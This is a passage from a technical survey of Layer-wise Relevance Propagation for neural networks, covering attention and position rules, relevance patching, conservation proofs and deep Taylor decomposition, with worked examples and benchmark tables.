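Here xᵢ is a score, sᵢ is the attention weight that softmax computes from it, and Rᵢ′ is the relevance assigned to that weight. The incoming relevances are 0.881 and 0, so the first score receives 2 × (0.881 − 0.881 × 0.881), or about 0.21. The second score is zero, so it receives nothing. The remaining 0.67 goes to a bias term that belongs to no input. The product rule then splits the 0.21 equally between the query and the first key.

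| Method | First value | Query | First key | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1.762 | 0.420 | 0.420 | 2.602 |
| Constant attention weights | 1.762 | 0 | 0 | 1.762 |
| AttnLRP | 0.881 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 1.091 |

AttnLRP therefore doesn't strictly conserve relevance, since 38 percent of the relevance in this example never reaches an input. Achtibat and colleagues accept this because softmax gives positive outputs even when every score is zero, so the scores can't account for all of its output. They count the bias as an extra neuron, as Bach and colleagues did, and regard its relevance as preserved. Earlier methods avoided the loss by handling the bias differently, but most of them can become numerically unstable.

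Adding the same constant to every score can also change how the softmax rule distributes relevance, even though it leaves the softmax output unchanged. Subtracting 2 from both scores changes them from 2 and 0 to 0 and −2, while the attention weights stay at 0.881 and 0.119. The rule still assigns a total of 0.21, but now all of it goes to the second token's score instead of the first's.

AttnLRP passes relevance unchanged through the division in layer normalisation, which has the same effect as treating the normalisation factor as a constant. Achtibat and colleagues derived this rule from a Taylor expansion around zero, giving a reason for what had been a practical fix.

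The AttnLRP paper compares its method with others on several language models. The LLaMA 2 test replaced tokens in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured the area between the two resulting curves of the model's output. The Mixtral and Flan-T5 tests used questions from SQuAD v2, a dataset in which the answer is marked in a passage of text, and counted how often the most relevant token lay inside the marked answer. Higher is better in every column.

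| Method | LLaMA 2, IMDB | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, SQuAD v2 | Flan-T5, SQuAD v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Constant attention weights | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Attention maps weighted by gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The difference between the two LRP methods is largest on Mixtral, which uses an additional softmax to choose between specialised subnetworks. Their scores are close on Flan-T5, which has only standard attention layers. The SQuAD columns are weaker evidence of faithfulness than the others because they are based on the assumption that the model relied only on the marked answer, which Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge is not entirely accurate. On a vision transformer, most of the improvement came from using LRP-γ in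 the linear layers. Adding it to the constant-weights method raised the score from 2.53 to 6.06, close to AttnLRP's 6.19.

### Relevance for token positions

Attention ignores word order unless the network encodes each token's position. Some models add a position vector to each token's vector at the input. Others, including the LLaMA models, rotate the queries and keys by angles that depend on the position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier LRP methods lose relevance because they assign none to these encodings.

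For added position vectors, they use the ordinary LRP-ε rule. If a token contributes 3 to an entry and its position contributes 1, a relevance of 4 splits into 3 and 1, apart from the tiny effect of ε. Leaving out the position's share would break conservation. For rotated queries and keys, they treat the rotation as another factor and give it half the relevance of the rotated query plus half that of the rotated key. This requires a method such as AttnLRP, because treating attention weights as constants would prevent relevance from reaching the rotation.

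Bakish and colleagues prove that their rules for rotations conserve relevance. However, each token's final score is the sum of only the positive parts of its word and position relevances. The scores users see therefore need not sum to the output and contain no evidence against the prediction.

They tested the method by restoring tokens in order of relevance and measuring the area under the curve. The middle column gives the results using only the positions' relevance.

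| Model and task | AttnLRP | Positions only | Words and positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B, IMDB reviews | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0.796 |
| LLaMA 3 8B, multiple-choice questions | 0.365 | 0.374 | 0.377 |
| LLaMA 3 8B, next token | 0.559 | 0.557 | 0.562 |

Positional relevance alone does surprisingly well, but it also depends on the words, because it comes from the rotated queries and keys, which carry the tokens' content. The improvement also depends on keeping a separate positional share for every layer, as Bakish and colleagues do. Without this, the IMDB score fell to 0.759, below AttnLRP's.

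### One rule for each operation

New architectures usually need new LRP code. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, note that AttnLRP's software requires a modified copy of each model it supports. Their program, DynamicLRP, instead has rules for 47 elementary array operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication. It uses the computation graph, which deep-learning software keeps as a record of every operation in the forward pass so that it can calculate gradients.

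This graph stores only the values needed to compute gradients, which are sometimes too few for LRP. The derivative of a sum with respect to each term is 1, so the graph does not have to store the terms, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP postpones the division and continues through the graph until it finds stored values from which it can recompute the terms. Lee and Millan Arias call the placeholder for a postponed division a promise.

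Lee and Millan Arias checked the computation graphs of 15 architectures for language, images and audio, and had rules for 31,440 of the 31,465 operations, or 99.92 percent. Of the 25 missing operations, 24 were a variant of splitting an array in a Mamba model. This coverage does not show that the rules give good explanations. For addition, they suggest dividing relevance in proportion to the absolute size of the terms. Bach and colleagues' counterexample used this kind of division, and in it evidence against the object looked like evidence for it.

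Lee and Millan Arias measured the area between the two perturbation curves and found that DynamicLRP did about as well as specialised programs. On VGG-16 it scored 1.77, compared with 1.69 for Zennit, an established LRP library. On a vision transformer, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46. But for that test they had configured DynamicLRP to behave like AttnLRP and to skip the softmax, so the tie mainly shows that the two programs compute similar things.

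For questions from SQuAD v2, the most relevant token lay inside the labelled answer 93.70 percent of the time for RoBERTa-large and 95.06 percent for Flan-T5-large. It lay inside the model's own answer 97.47 and 98.64 percent of the time, respectively. The second comparison is a better test of an explanation, because a faithful explanation of a wrong answer should not point to the right one. Achtibat and colleagues had reported 94 percent for AttnLRP against the labels, but they used a larger version of Flan-T5, so the results are not directly comparable.

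Lee and Millan Arias write that DynamicLRP maintains LRP's "theoretical guarantees", meaning that each operation should pass on as much relevance as it receives and that the rules have a basis in Taylor expansions. With AttnLRP's softmax rule, which they use for Flan-T5, the relevance passed on equals the relevance received only if the bias term's share is included. The paper's one numbered theorem is about running time and memory, and it shows that running time grows at the same rate as that of an ordinary backward pass.

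### Relevance patching and circuits

Achtibat and colleagues used relevance scores to find a neuron in the language model Phi-1.5 that responds to texts about cold places. When they switched it off and amplified a neuron associated with sweets, the model wrote that ice bears live in the treats of a candy store.

Researchers who look for circuits, small groups of components responsible for a particular behaviour, usually test components with activation patching. They run the model on one prompt, replace a component's output with its output on a second prompt, and measure how the answer changes. This takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the difference between each component's two outputs by the gradient.

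Relevance patching replaces that gradient with the factor by which LRP multiplies a component's output to obtain its relevance. In *RelP*, Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) tested it on 100 pairs of prompts such as "After Tom and Ann went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", where the model should answer "Ann". The second prompt in each pair swaps the names. They calculated the correlation between each fast method's estimates and the results of activation patching, where 1 is perfect agreement. In the table, the first number is for attribution patching and the second for relevance patching. The residual stream is the running total that carries each token's vector from layer to layer, and MLPs are the fully connected parts of the network.

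| Component | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large | Gemma2-2B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.753 → 0.968 | 0.740 → 0.853 | 0.391 → 0.769 | 0.230 → 0.549 |
| Attention outputs | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.395 → 0.569 |
| MLP outputs | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.471 → 0.622 |

Relevance patching did better in 23 of 24 comparisons across all eight models. Jafari and colleagues did not hold the attention weights constant, so the improvement came from their other rules, including the one that treats the normalisation factor as constant. The correlations were lowest on Qwen2-7B, the largest model they tested, so it is unclear how well the method works on larger models.

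Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, applied relevance patching to single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, this time with constant attention weights. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. They selected neurons using 300 pairs of sentences, then tested the selection on 40 other pairs by setting all other MLP neurons to their average outputs. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb. Relevance patching gave better circuits than Integrated Gradients in almost every setting, and needed one backward pass instead of ten.

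Arora and colleagues also prove that their scores satisfy conservation, provided each multiplication inside an MLP passes on only half the gradient. The proof applies to a simplified model in which the attention weights, the normalisation factors and part of each activation function are constant. The evidence that the selected neurons control the original model's behaviour comes from testing the circuits on that model. On a benchmark with larger components, such as whole attention heads and MLPs, relevance patching and a version of attribution patching with ordinary gradients both had an average error of 0.08.

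## What is proved about the scores by construction

Conservation is the property that LRP papers most often call a guarantee, and its proof takes only a few lines. A rule conserves relevance from one layer to the next if it meets two conditions:

- The messages that a neuron sends to the layer below add up to its own relevance.
- The relevance of a lower neuron is the sum of all the messages it receives.

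### Why the relevances add up

Let Rⱼ←ₖ be the message from neuron k to neuron j in the layer below. The first condition is Rₖ = Σⱼ Rⱼ←ₖ, and the second is Rⱼ = Σₖ Rⱼ←ₖ. Therefore

Σₖ Rₖ = Σₖ Σⱼ Rⱼ←ₖ = Σⱼ Σₖ Rⱼ←ₖ = Σⱼ Rⱼ

The middle step swaps the order of the two sums, which never changes a finite total. In the three-feature network, the LRP-0 messages from h₁ total 4 and those from h₂ total −1, for a sum of 3. Adding the same six messages feature by feature gives 5 + 1 − 3, which is also 3. Repeating the argument for every layer shows that the relevance scores of the input features sum to the output score.

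Bach and colleagues made both conditions part of the definition of LRP, so a new rule only needs to be checked for whether each neuron passes on all of its relevance, Rₖ. Most rules send each input a fraction of Rₖ, so the fractions have to add up to 1. For LRP-0 the fractions are zⱼₖ / zₖ, which add up to 1 if the total zₖ is not zero and includes only the contributions zⱼₖ.

### Where relevance goes missing

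The ε term violates this condition at every neuron, because under LRP-ε a neuron passes on only the fraction |zₖ| / (|zₖ| + ε) of its relevance. In the example with ε = 1, the output neuron passes on three quarters of 3, giving 3 to h₁ and −0.75 to h₂. Then h₁ passes on two thirds of its relevance and h₂ passes on half, which leaves 2 − 0.375 = 1.625 for the features. Because relevance can be negative, losses at different neurons can cancel, so a correct total doesn't prove that every neuron conserved its relevance.

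Biases have a similar effect. Suppose h₁ has a bias of 2. For the input (1, 1, 1), it then outputs 4, and the score rises from 3 to 7. LRP-0 gives h₁ a relevance of 8, half of which comes from the bias. The features still get (5, 1, −3), which sums to 3, and the remaining 4 is not assigned to any feature.

Dividing the missing 4 equally among the features, as Bach and colleagues do with the bias of a linear classifier, gives (6.33, 2.33, −1.67). Leaving the bias out of the denominator gives (9, 3, −5). Both sum to 7. In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri instead treat the bias as an extra input that always equals 1, which restores the total without changing the features' relevances. On 200 photographs, the relevances of VGG-16's pixels and biases summed to the score to within about one part in a million under every rule they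 tested. The biases received on average 92 percent of the score under LRP-0 and 16 percent under the z⁺ rule.

LRP-αβ has a less obvious gap, because its messages add up correctly only at neurons with both positive and negative contributions. If a neuron has no negative contributions, software usually drops the undefined term, and the neuron sends out α times the relevance it received. Gibaru and Nyiri work through a small network with α = 2 and β = 1, where a neuron with a relevance of 12 sends out 24. The inputs' relevances sum to 18, although the score is 6. They fix this by using the z⁺ rule at neurons without negative contributions and its negative counterpart at neurons without positive ones.

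The z⁺ rule itself fails where all of a neuron's input contributions are negative. This hardly matters in an ordinary ReLU network, where such a neuron is normally inactive, but it does in ConvNeXt-Tiny, an image classifier whose neurons can output negative values. The rule lost 45 percent of the score in the median photograph on that network.

### Skip connections

Residual networks (ResNets) contain skip connections, which carry the input of a block of layers around the block and add it to the block's output. The layer-by-layer proof assumes that each layer feeds only the next one, so a program needs a rule for how much relevance to send down each path. Sending the full amount down both would double the total at that point.

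*Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (Otsuki, Iida and colleagues, 2024) compares ways of splitting relevance between a skip connection and the block it bypasses. One gives each path half. Another divides the relevance in proportion to the absolute values of the two paths' outputs. If the skip connection carries 3 and the block adds 1, a relevance of 4 splits into 3 and 1. The proportional split conserves relevance because the two fractions have the same denominator and their numerators add up to it. A third option sends nothing through skip connections that leave their input unchanged. The other two options also conserve relevance, and the researchers chose the proportional split after preliminary experiments.

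Taking absolute values discards the sign of the block's contribution. If the block adds −1 instead of 1, the split is still 3 and 1, so the block gets positive relevance even though it lowers the result. LRP-0 would give the two paths 6 and −2. The published heatmaps also go through a final step that rounds the pixel values to a few levels, because the raw relevance tends to concentrate in irrelevant regions. The conservation proof covers only the relevances before rounding, so the rounded values need not sum to the score.

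*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, an earlier paper by Nyiri and Gibaru, gives up the exact sum in order to avoid dividing by small totals. In a fully connected layer, its rule divides by Mₖ, the number of inputs that neuron k has:

message from k to j = (zⱼₖ / Mₖ) × Rₖ

In the original example, h₁ receives (4/2) × 3 = 6 and h₂ receives (−1/2) × 3 = −1.5. The features then receive (4.5, 1.5, −2.5), which sum to 3.5 instead of 3. Nyiri and Gibaru describe this as conservation up to a factor. This property is very weak because any heatmap with a nonzero sum can be rescaled to match a nonzero score.

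The factor also varies inside the network. Here h₁ passes on two thirds of its relevance and h₂ only one third. The relevances arriving from the two paths of a skip connection can therefore differ greatly in size, and Nyiri and Gibaru found that this produced artefacts in the heatmaps. They rescale the relevance on each path so that its total is the same at both ends. The rescaling divides by a sum that may be small, so, as they acknowledge, the problem they set out to avoid can return there.

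### Many heatmaps have the right sum

Conservation is a single equation in the 50,176 relevances of a heatmap for a 224 × 224 image. This means 50,175 of them can take any value, and the last can still be chosen to make the sum exactly right.

Montavon and colleagues add a second requirement for networks whose output is never negative. They call a heatmap "consistent" if it is conservative and contains no negative relevance. A consistent heatmap must be blank when the score is zero, because positive and negative relevances can't cancel. But they point out that two useless methods also meet this definition. One spreads the score evenly over all pixels, which gives (1, 1, 1) for the example input, and the other assigns all of it to the first pixel, which gives (3, 0, 0). LRP-0 doesn't meet the definition because it gives x₃ a relevance of −3, even though x₃ lowers the score.

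Bach and colleagues suggest another constraint for neurons with positive relevance and a positive total. If one positive contribution to such a neuron is larger than another, its message must be at least as large as the other's. Equal messages satisfy this constraint, so it doesn't exclude the even heatmap either. Montavon and colleagues conclude that nobody can list in advance all the properties that make a heatmap meaningful. In their view, the rest must come from the choice of algorithm, with the formal properties as a check.

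Two rules can both conserve the score and still perform very differently in perturbation tests. On VGG-16, Gibaru and Nyiri measured the area between the two perturbation curves, as in the AttnLRP tests, but blurred patches of each photograph instead of replacing tokens. The area, where higher is better, was 0.053 for LRP-0, 0.431 for the z⁺ rule and −0.001 for random heatmaps. Both rules conserved the score almost perfectly once the biases were included.

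### LRP-0 and the gradient

The match between LRP-0 and gradient × input, noted earlier, is exact for ReLU networks without biases. The proof works backward from the output and shows that every neuron's relevance equals its output multiplied by the slope of the score with respect to that output:

Rₖ = aₖ × ∂f/∂aₖ

1. At the output neuron, the relevance is f and the slope of f with respect to itself is 1, so the formula holds.
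2. Suppose it holds for every neuron k in some layer. An active ReLU neuron outputs its total, so aₖ = zₖ and Rₖ / zₖ = ∂f/∂aₖ. An inactive neuron has no relevance and passes back no slope.
3. The relevance of a neuron j in the layer below is therefore Rⱼ = Σₖ aⱼwⱼₖ × (Rₖ / zₖ) = aⱼ × Σₖ wⱼₖ × ∂f/∂aₖ, where the sums cover only the active neurons k.
4. By the chain rule, the last sum is the slope of f with respect to aⱼ. The formula holds for the lower layer too, and so on down to the input features.

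In the example, the ratios Rₖ / zₖ are 2 and −1, which are the slopes of y with respect to h₁ and h₂. Both methods give (5, 1, −3). For the input (1, 2, 1), the score is 4 and both methods give (5, 2, −3).

The equality also holds with biases, provided that zₖ includes them, because an active neuron still outputs its total. But the relevances no longer sum to the score. In the earlier example, the features kept the relevances (5, 1, −3) because the slopes had not changed, so the relevances still summed to 3 when the score rose to 7.

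This result weakens one of the original arguments for LRP. Bach and colleagues contrasted dividing up a prediction with measuring its slopes, but in these networks LRP-0 divides up the score simply by multiplying each input by its slope. Anyone claiming that LRP improves on gradients therefore has to specify which LRP rule they mean. Gibaru and Nyiri show that the z⁺ and αβ rules can also be written as each input multiplied by a factor from a modified backward pass, but these factors are not the network's slopes.

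LRP-0 heatmaps can also change suddenly, as the gradient does. In the example, h₂ switches off when x₁ rises past 2 while the other features stay at 1. The score passes through 8 at that point without a jump, but the LRP-0 heatmap changes from about (10, 1, −3) just below it to about (8, 2, −2) just above it. Both heatmaps sum to 8, so checking conservation would not reveal the jump. The z⁺ rule gives about (6.4, 1.6, 0) on both sides. Gibaru and Nyiri prove a general version of this contrast for isolated switching points. When they added tiny random noise to photographs, the LRP-0 heatmaps of VGG-16 changed by 1.5 percent and the z⁺ heatmaps by 0.06 percent. At a max-pooling layer, however, the heatmap from any of these rules can jump when a different neuron becomes the largest.

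In other architectures, LRP-0 and gradient × input can differ a great deal. ConvNeXt-Tiny uses GELU, a smooth activation function whose output divided by its input differs from its slope. It also contains layer normalisation, and Gibaru and Nyiri hold the normalisation factor constant when they apply LRP. The rank correlation between the two heatmaps was 0.12. LRP-0 scored 0.216 in the blurring test, compared with 0.063 for gradient × input.

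### How large the relevances can become

Some newer theorems go beyond the sum. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, set limits on the relevances themselves. They write each backward step as a matrix whose columns sum to 1 and study LRP-αβ with α = 1 + β. If the backward pass starts with a relevance of 1, then after t layers

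- the positive relevances total at most 2ᵗ⁻¹(1 + β)ᵗ
- the negative relevances total at least −2ᵗ⁻¹β(1 + β)ᵗ⁻¹, if β is above zero.

The proof tracks the sign of relevance from one layer to the next. Positive relevance in a layer comes either from positive relevance above, multiplied by at most 1 + β, or from negative relevance above, multiplied by a factor of magnitude at most β. In the example, α = 2 and β = 1 gave relevances of (11, 1, −9). After dividing by the score of 3, the positive relevances sum to 4 and the negative to −3, within the limits of 8 and −4.

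With β = 0, every relevance lies between 0 and 1. With β = 1, the limit on the positive total in a 16-layer network is about 2.1 billion, which is too large to be informative. These limits don't depend on the network's weights, whereas the corresponding limit for gradients grows with them. But this is true only when propagation starts from 1, and ordinary LRP starts from the output score, which depends on the weights.

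Binder and colleagues use these limits to study averages. In medical imaging, for example, researchers may average the heatmaps of many copies of one picture with slightly different colours. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard theorem about averages of bounded random quantities, gives a number of copies that is certain to be enough:

m = (range² / 2t²) × ln(2/δ)

Here t is now the permitted error, δ is the probability of exceeding it, and the range is the distance between the lowest and highest possible relevance. For β = 0, the range is 1. Keeping the error to at most 0.01 with 95 percent probability requires about 18,400 copies, and that error is still much larger than the average relevance of a pixel in a 224 × 224 image, which is 0.00002. The theorem is therefore more useful for comparing methods than for choosing a number of copies. It also concerns only whether the average converges,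 which can happen even if the heatmap is wrong in the same way for every copy.

For LRP-γ, the limits hold only if γ is greater than 1 and large enough to outweigh the negative contributions throughout the network. This condition depends on the weights, and the γ = 0.25 that Montavon recommends for VGG-16 doesn't meet it. In the supplementary tests for *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, which used 1,000 ImageNet pictures and three networks, heatmaps became less faithful when β was too high or γ too low. In one example with a vision transformer, a γ of 10 was too low and 1,000 was suitable.

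### Relevance as a measure and as a flow

Two papers from 2026 rebuild LRP on more general mathematics. In *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) assign a relevance to every walk, which is a path through the network with one neuron per layer. The relevances of all walks sum to 1, and the relevance of a set of walks is the sum of its members' relevances. These are the rules of probability, except that values can be negative.

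The example has six walks, and their relevances are the six LRP-0 messages divided by 3. The two walks through x₁ total 5/3, which is x₁'s share of the score. The walk through both x₂ and h₁ has relevance 2/3. All walks through h₁ total 4/3, so x₂ accounts for half of what passes through h₁. Deep networks have too many walks to list, but the paper's main theorem shows that an LRP backward pass computes such sums without listing them. The theorem requires that the unnormalised contributions to each neuron have a positive sum, and that the output relevances do too.

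This theorem identifies what LRP computes. The total is 1 by definition, and whether the numbers reflect the network's behaviour is a separate question. Xiong and colleagues tested this by removing sets of neurons in different layers, separately and together, to find how much of the score depended on the sets jointly. For pairs of layers in a small digit classifier, this joint effect had a correlation of 0.95 with joint relevance, compared with 0.46 for the sum of ordinary LRP relevances. The correlation with joint relevance fell to 0.45 for three layers, and it was 0.53 for channels in VGG-16.

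The optimal-transport theorem of Gibaru and Nyiri reduces choosing a rule to choosing a reference, which assigns a number to each connection. LRP-0 uses the signed contributions as its reference, and the z⁺ rule uses the positive ones. However, the theorem holds for almost any reference. If every connection in the example has the reference value 1, the unique optimal flow produces the heatmap (1, 1, 1). If only the connections from x₁ and h₁ have nonzero values, it produces (3, 0, 0).

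Gibaru and Nyiri also use the framework to derive a new rule, Sinkhorn Relevance Propagation, which looks for the conserving flow closest to the whole forward flow instead of matching proportions neuron by neuron. On VGG-16 it took 22 seconds per image, compared with 0.16 for the z⁺ rule, and scored lower in the blurring test, at 0.329. Multiplying a hidden neuron's output by a constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant can also change the rule's heatmaps, although the network still computes the same function.

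## Deriving the rules from Taylor expansions

Deep Taylor decomposition derives the propagation rules from Taylor expansions, whereas the proofs so far take a rule as given and derive properties of its scores. Montavon and colleagues proposed the method in 2015 and published the journal version in 2017. Most of them had also worked on the original LRP paper, and they conceded that its choice of rules had been mainly heuristic.

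The 2019 overview chapter that introduced LRP-γ presents deep Taylor decomposition as LRP's theoretical justification. Holzinger and several co-authors, including Wojciech Samek of the original LRP team, went further in 2022, listing among LRP's main advantages "its theoretical underpinning making it a trustworthy and robust explanation method". Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, quote that sentence and argue the theory can't support it.

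### Expanding the score around a root point

The first-order Taylor expansion of a function f around a reference point x̃ is

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σᵢ (slope for xᵢ at x̃) × (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

If x̃ is a root point, f(x̃) is zero and the terms of the sum account for the whole score. Each term belongs to one feature and can serve as that feature's relevance. Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with a building detector. The root point is a copy of the input photograph with the building blurred, so that the detector outputs zero. Only pixels that differ between the two pictures receive relevance, so the surrounding trees and sky receive none.

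The heatmap depends heavily on the choice of root point. In the three-feature network, the score at (1, 1, 1) is 3 and the slopes are 5, 1 and −3. The root (0.4, 1, 1) differs from the input only in x₁, so its heatmap is (3, 0, 0). The root (1, 1, 2) differs only in x₃ and gives (0, 0, 3). The nearest root is about (0.57, 0.91, 1.26), which gives (2.14, 0.09, 0.77). All three heatmaps sum to 3 because these roots lie in the same linear region as the input, where the expansion is exact. The point (0, −1, 0) is also a root, but both hidden neurons are off there, so every slope is zero and the expansion gives (0, 0, 0), which accounts for none of the score.

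Montavon and colleagues want a root that removes the object and changes little else, such as the nearest one. A root like this is hard to find in a deep network because every picture needs its own optimisation, which may get stuck. A change too small to see may also bring the score to zero, and the difference between the picture and the root then means nothing to a person. The gradients are also noisy, a problem known as shattered gradients. Sixt and Landgraf suggest that the more general problem is the size of the linear regions. In the worst case, the number of regions grows exponentially with the network's depth, which leaves very little room around the input for a valid root.

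Montavon and colleagues tried the whole-network expansion on their digit images. It lost a large part of the score even in a network with one hidden layer, and with two layers the heatmaps were noisy and incomplete. For CaffeNet and GoogleNet, the root search needed too much computation.

### One neuron at a time

A single ReLU neuron is much easier to expand because its output is linear in its inputs while it is active, which makes a first-order expansion exact. *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks* (2016), a short paper on the same theory, describes the strategy as starting from a decomposition that people accept as correct for single neurons, then extending it to larger models with as few changes as possible.

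Take an active neuron with output h = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b, and suppose for now that its relevance equals its output. Starting at the input x, move in some direction v until the output reaches zero:

x̃ = x − t·v, where t = h / Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ

Feature i has slope wᵢ and has moved by t·vᵢ, so its relevance is

Rᵢ = wᵢ · t · vᵢ = (wᵢvᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ) × h

This already has the form of a propagation rule, with fractions that add up to 1. Only the direction v is left to choose.

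If the inputs can take any real value, Montavon and colleagues choose the nearest root. Because the function is linear, the shortest path to that root runs along the weight vector, so v = w. The fractions are then proportional to wᵢ², which gives the w² rule.

Inputs from a ReLU layer can't be negative, but the nearest root may have negative values. Montavon and colleagues therefore search for a root by shrinking the inputs with positive weights toward zero and leaving the others unchanged, so vᵢ is xᵢ for a positive weight and zero otherwise. The fractions become proportional to xᵢwᵢ⁺, which is the z⁺ rule. For pixel inputs, they move each pixel toward the allowed value that most reduces the neuron's activation, which gives the zᴮ rule.

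The z⁺ line always contains a root if the bias is zero or negative. Once all the helpful inputs have reached zero, only harmful inputs and the bias remain, and their total can't be positive. With a positive bias, the line may not contain a root. If h₁ in the example has a bias of 2, its total is still 1 at (0, 0, 1), the end of the line. CaffeNet and GoogleNet have positive biases, so Montavon and colleagues treated these as extra neurons that could absorb relevance.

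The table applies several directions to h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − x₃) at the input (1, 1, 1), where its output is 2. The direction for LRP-γ comes from Sixt and Landgraf. The last row uses a direction chosen to make the three relevances equal.

| Rule | Direction v | Root point | Relevances |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (2, 1, −1) |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | (2, 2, 1) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | (1.6, 0.8, −0.4) |
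| w² | (2, 1, −1) | (0.33, 0.67, 1.33) | (1.33, 0.33, 0.33) |
| z⁺ | (1, 1, 0) | (0.33, 0.33, 1) | (1.33, 0.67, 0) |
| Even split | (0.5, 1, −1) | (0.67, 0.33, 1.67) | (0.67, 0.67, 0.67) |

All five rows are exact expansions of the same neuron at the same input, and none of the root points has a negative coordinate. When no weight is zero, any split of the relevance is possible, because setting vᵢ = sᵢ / wᵢ gives feature i the fraction sᵢ.

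A preference for nearby roots doesn't single out the z⁺ rule either. In this example, the nearest root, which gives the w² rule, is a valid input after a ReLU, and the z⁺ root is farther away. Montavon and colleagues reasonably chose the z⁺ line for convenience, because finding the nearest valid root can be difficult in general, whereas a root on this line has a simple formula.

### Repeating the step in a deep network

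The derivation assumed that the neuron's relevance equals its output. Montavon and colleagues first consider a network where this is true, with one layer of ReLU neurons, biases that are zero or negative, and a score equal to the sum of the neurons' outputs. Since the outputs can't be negative, the sum is zero only when all of them are zero. That point is the only available root, and expanding around it gives each neuron a relevance equal to its output. For such networks, they prove that the w², z⁺ and zᴮ rules conserve the score and never produce negative relevance, provided the inputs lie in the range each rule is designed for.

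Deeper networks need something more, because the relevance of a hidden neuron then depends on everything above it. To expand that relevance, one has to know how it varies with the neuron's inputs. One of the two solutions in the paper is to train an additional small network that predicts the relevance from the activations below. The other requires no training and assumes that

Rₖ = aₖ × cₖ, where cₖ is a positive constant.

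If this is true, the relevance behaves like the output of a ReLU neuron whose weights and bias are multiplied by cₖ. This factor appears in the numerator and denominator of the propagation rule, so it cancels, and the formulas for a single neuron apply again one layer down.

The z⁺ rule makes the assumption plausible. When the layer above uses it, the relevance of neuron k is aₖ times a factor that can't be negative. This factor depends on aₖ and other activations, but Montavon and colleagues argue that the dependence is weak and treat the factor as constant. The argument requires the z⁺ rule in every layer except the first, so it doesn't cover the composites that later became common.

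We can use the three-feature network to test whether the dependence is weak. The z⁺ rule gives h₁ a relevance of 3, which is 1.5 times its output. The exact formula for this factor is 2 − h₂/h₁. Between the input and the z⁺ root in the table, h₂ stays at 1 while h₁ shrinks from 2 to 0. The factor falls from 1.5 to 1 when h₁ reaches 1, and to 0 when h₁ reaches 0.5, well before the root. With LRP-0 in the upper layer, the factors are the slopes 2 and −1, which are constant within the linear region, but the negative one creates a different problem.

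On the digit images, the version without training conserved the score in a two-layer network, and its heatmaps looked about as good as those from the trained version. But the conservation result doesn't test the assumption that cₖ is constant, because conservation follows from the form of the rule either way.

### What Sixt and Landgraf proved about root points

Sixt and Landgraf took up the theory because of a puzzling result in *When Explanations Lie*, their earlier paper with Granz, which found that many heatmaps of this kind do not depend on the parameters of a network's later layers. Their new analysis concerns the repeated expansion in general, so it doesn't depend on any particular propagation rule.

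Its first proposition restricts the root at each layer to the linear region that the layers from there up to the output define around the current activations. In a ReLU network, a first-order expansion is reliable only if the slopes stay the same between the root and the input. The relevance at the top of the network is the score itself, so its slopes change wherever the score's do. Each relevance function further down is built from the one above and inherits these borders. Splitting the expansion into layers therefore does not widen the choice of roots, although the tiny regions of deep networks were a large part of the reason for splitting it.

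The z⁺ root of h₁ breaks this condition if the output neuron is also a ReLU, as in the networks that Sixt and Landgraf analyse. The root is at h₁ = 0, but the score 2h₁ − h₂ reaches zero when h₁ falls to 0.5. The output neuron switches off there, so the root lies in another linear region.

They also correct Montavon and colleagues, who required biases of zero or less so that the origin would always be a root. But the neuron max(0, x − 1) has an output and a slope of zero at the origin, so an expansion around the origin would assign no relevance to an input of 3, even though the neuron outputs 2 for that input.

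Sixt and Landgraf then consider root points that stay fixed when the input changes slightly. In the example, the relevance of h₁ is 2 × (h₁ − h̃₁), where h̃₁ is the root value. If h̃₁ is fixed, it drops out when we take slopes, and the relevance has exactly twice the slopes of h₁. The same thing happens in every layer. The slopes multiply down the network just as they do in an ordinary gradient calculation, and the result for feature i is

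Rᵢ(x) = Rᵢ(x̃) + (slope of the score for xᵢ) × (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

If the root is at zero and the relevance there is zero, this is gradient × input, so the known result for LRP-0 is a special case. Choosing one root for each linear region would satisfy the theory and save computation, since a root would have to be found only once per region. But the heatmaps could still jump at every border between regions, and Montavon and colleagues wanted something more stable than the gradient.

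If the root moves with the input, its movement also affects the relevance. Suppose h̃₁ changes by r whenever h₁ changes by 1. The relevance of h₁ then changes by 2(1 − r) instead of 2. Setting r = 0 gives the gradient again, r = 1 removes the path through h₁, and r = 2 reverses its sign. The theory restricts where a root may lie but not how fast it moves, so r can be any number even in a tiny region. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that a suitable choice of roots could justify virtually any heatmap. The z⁺ rule is one such choice, because its root moves as the inputs change.

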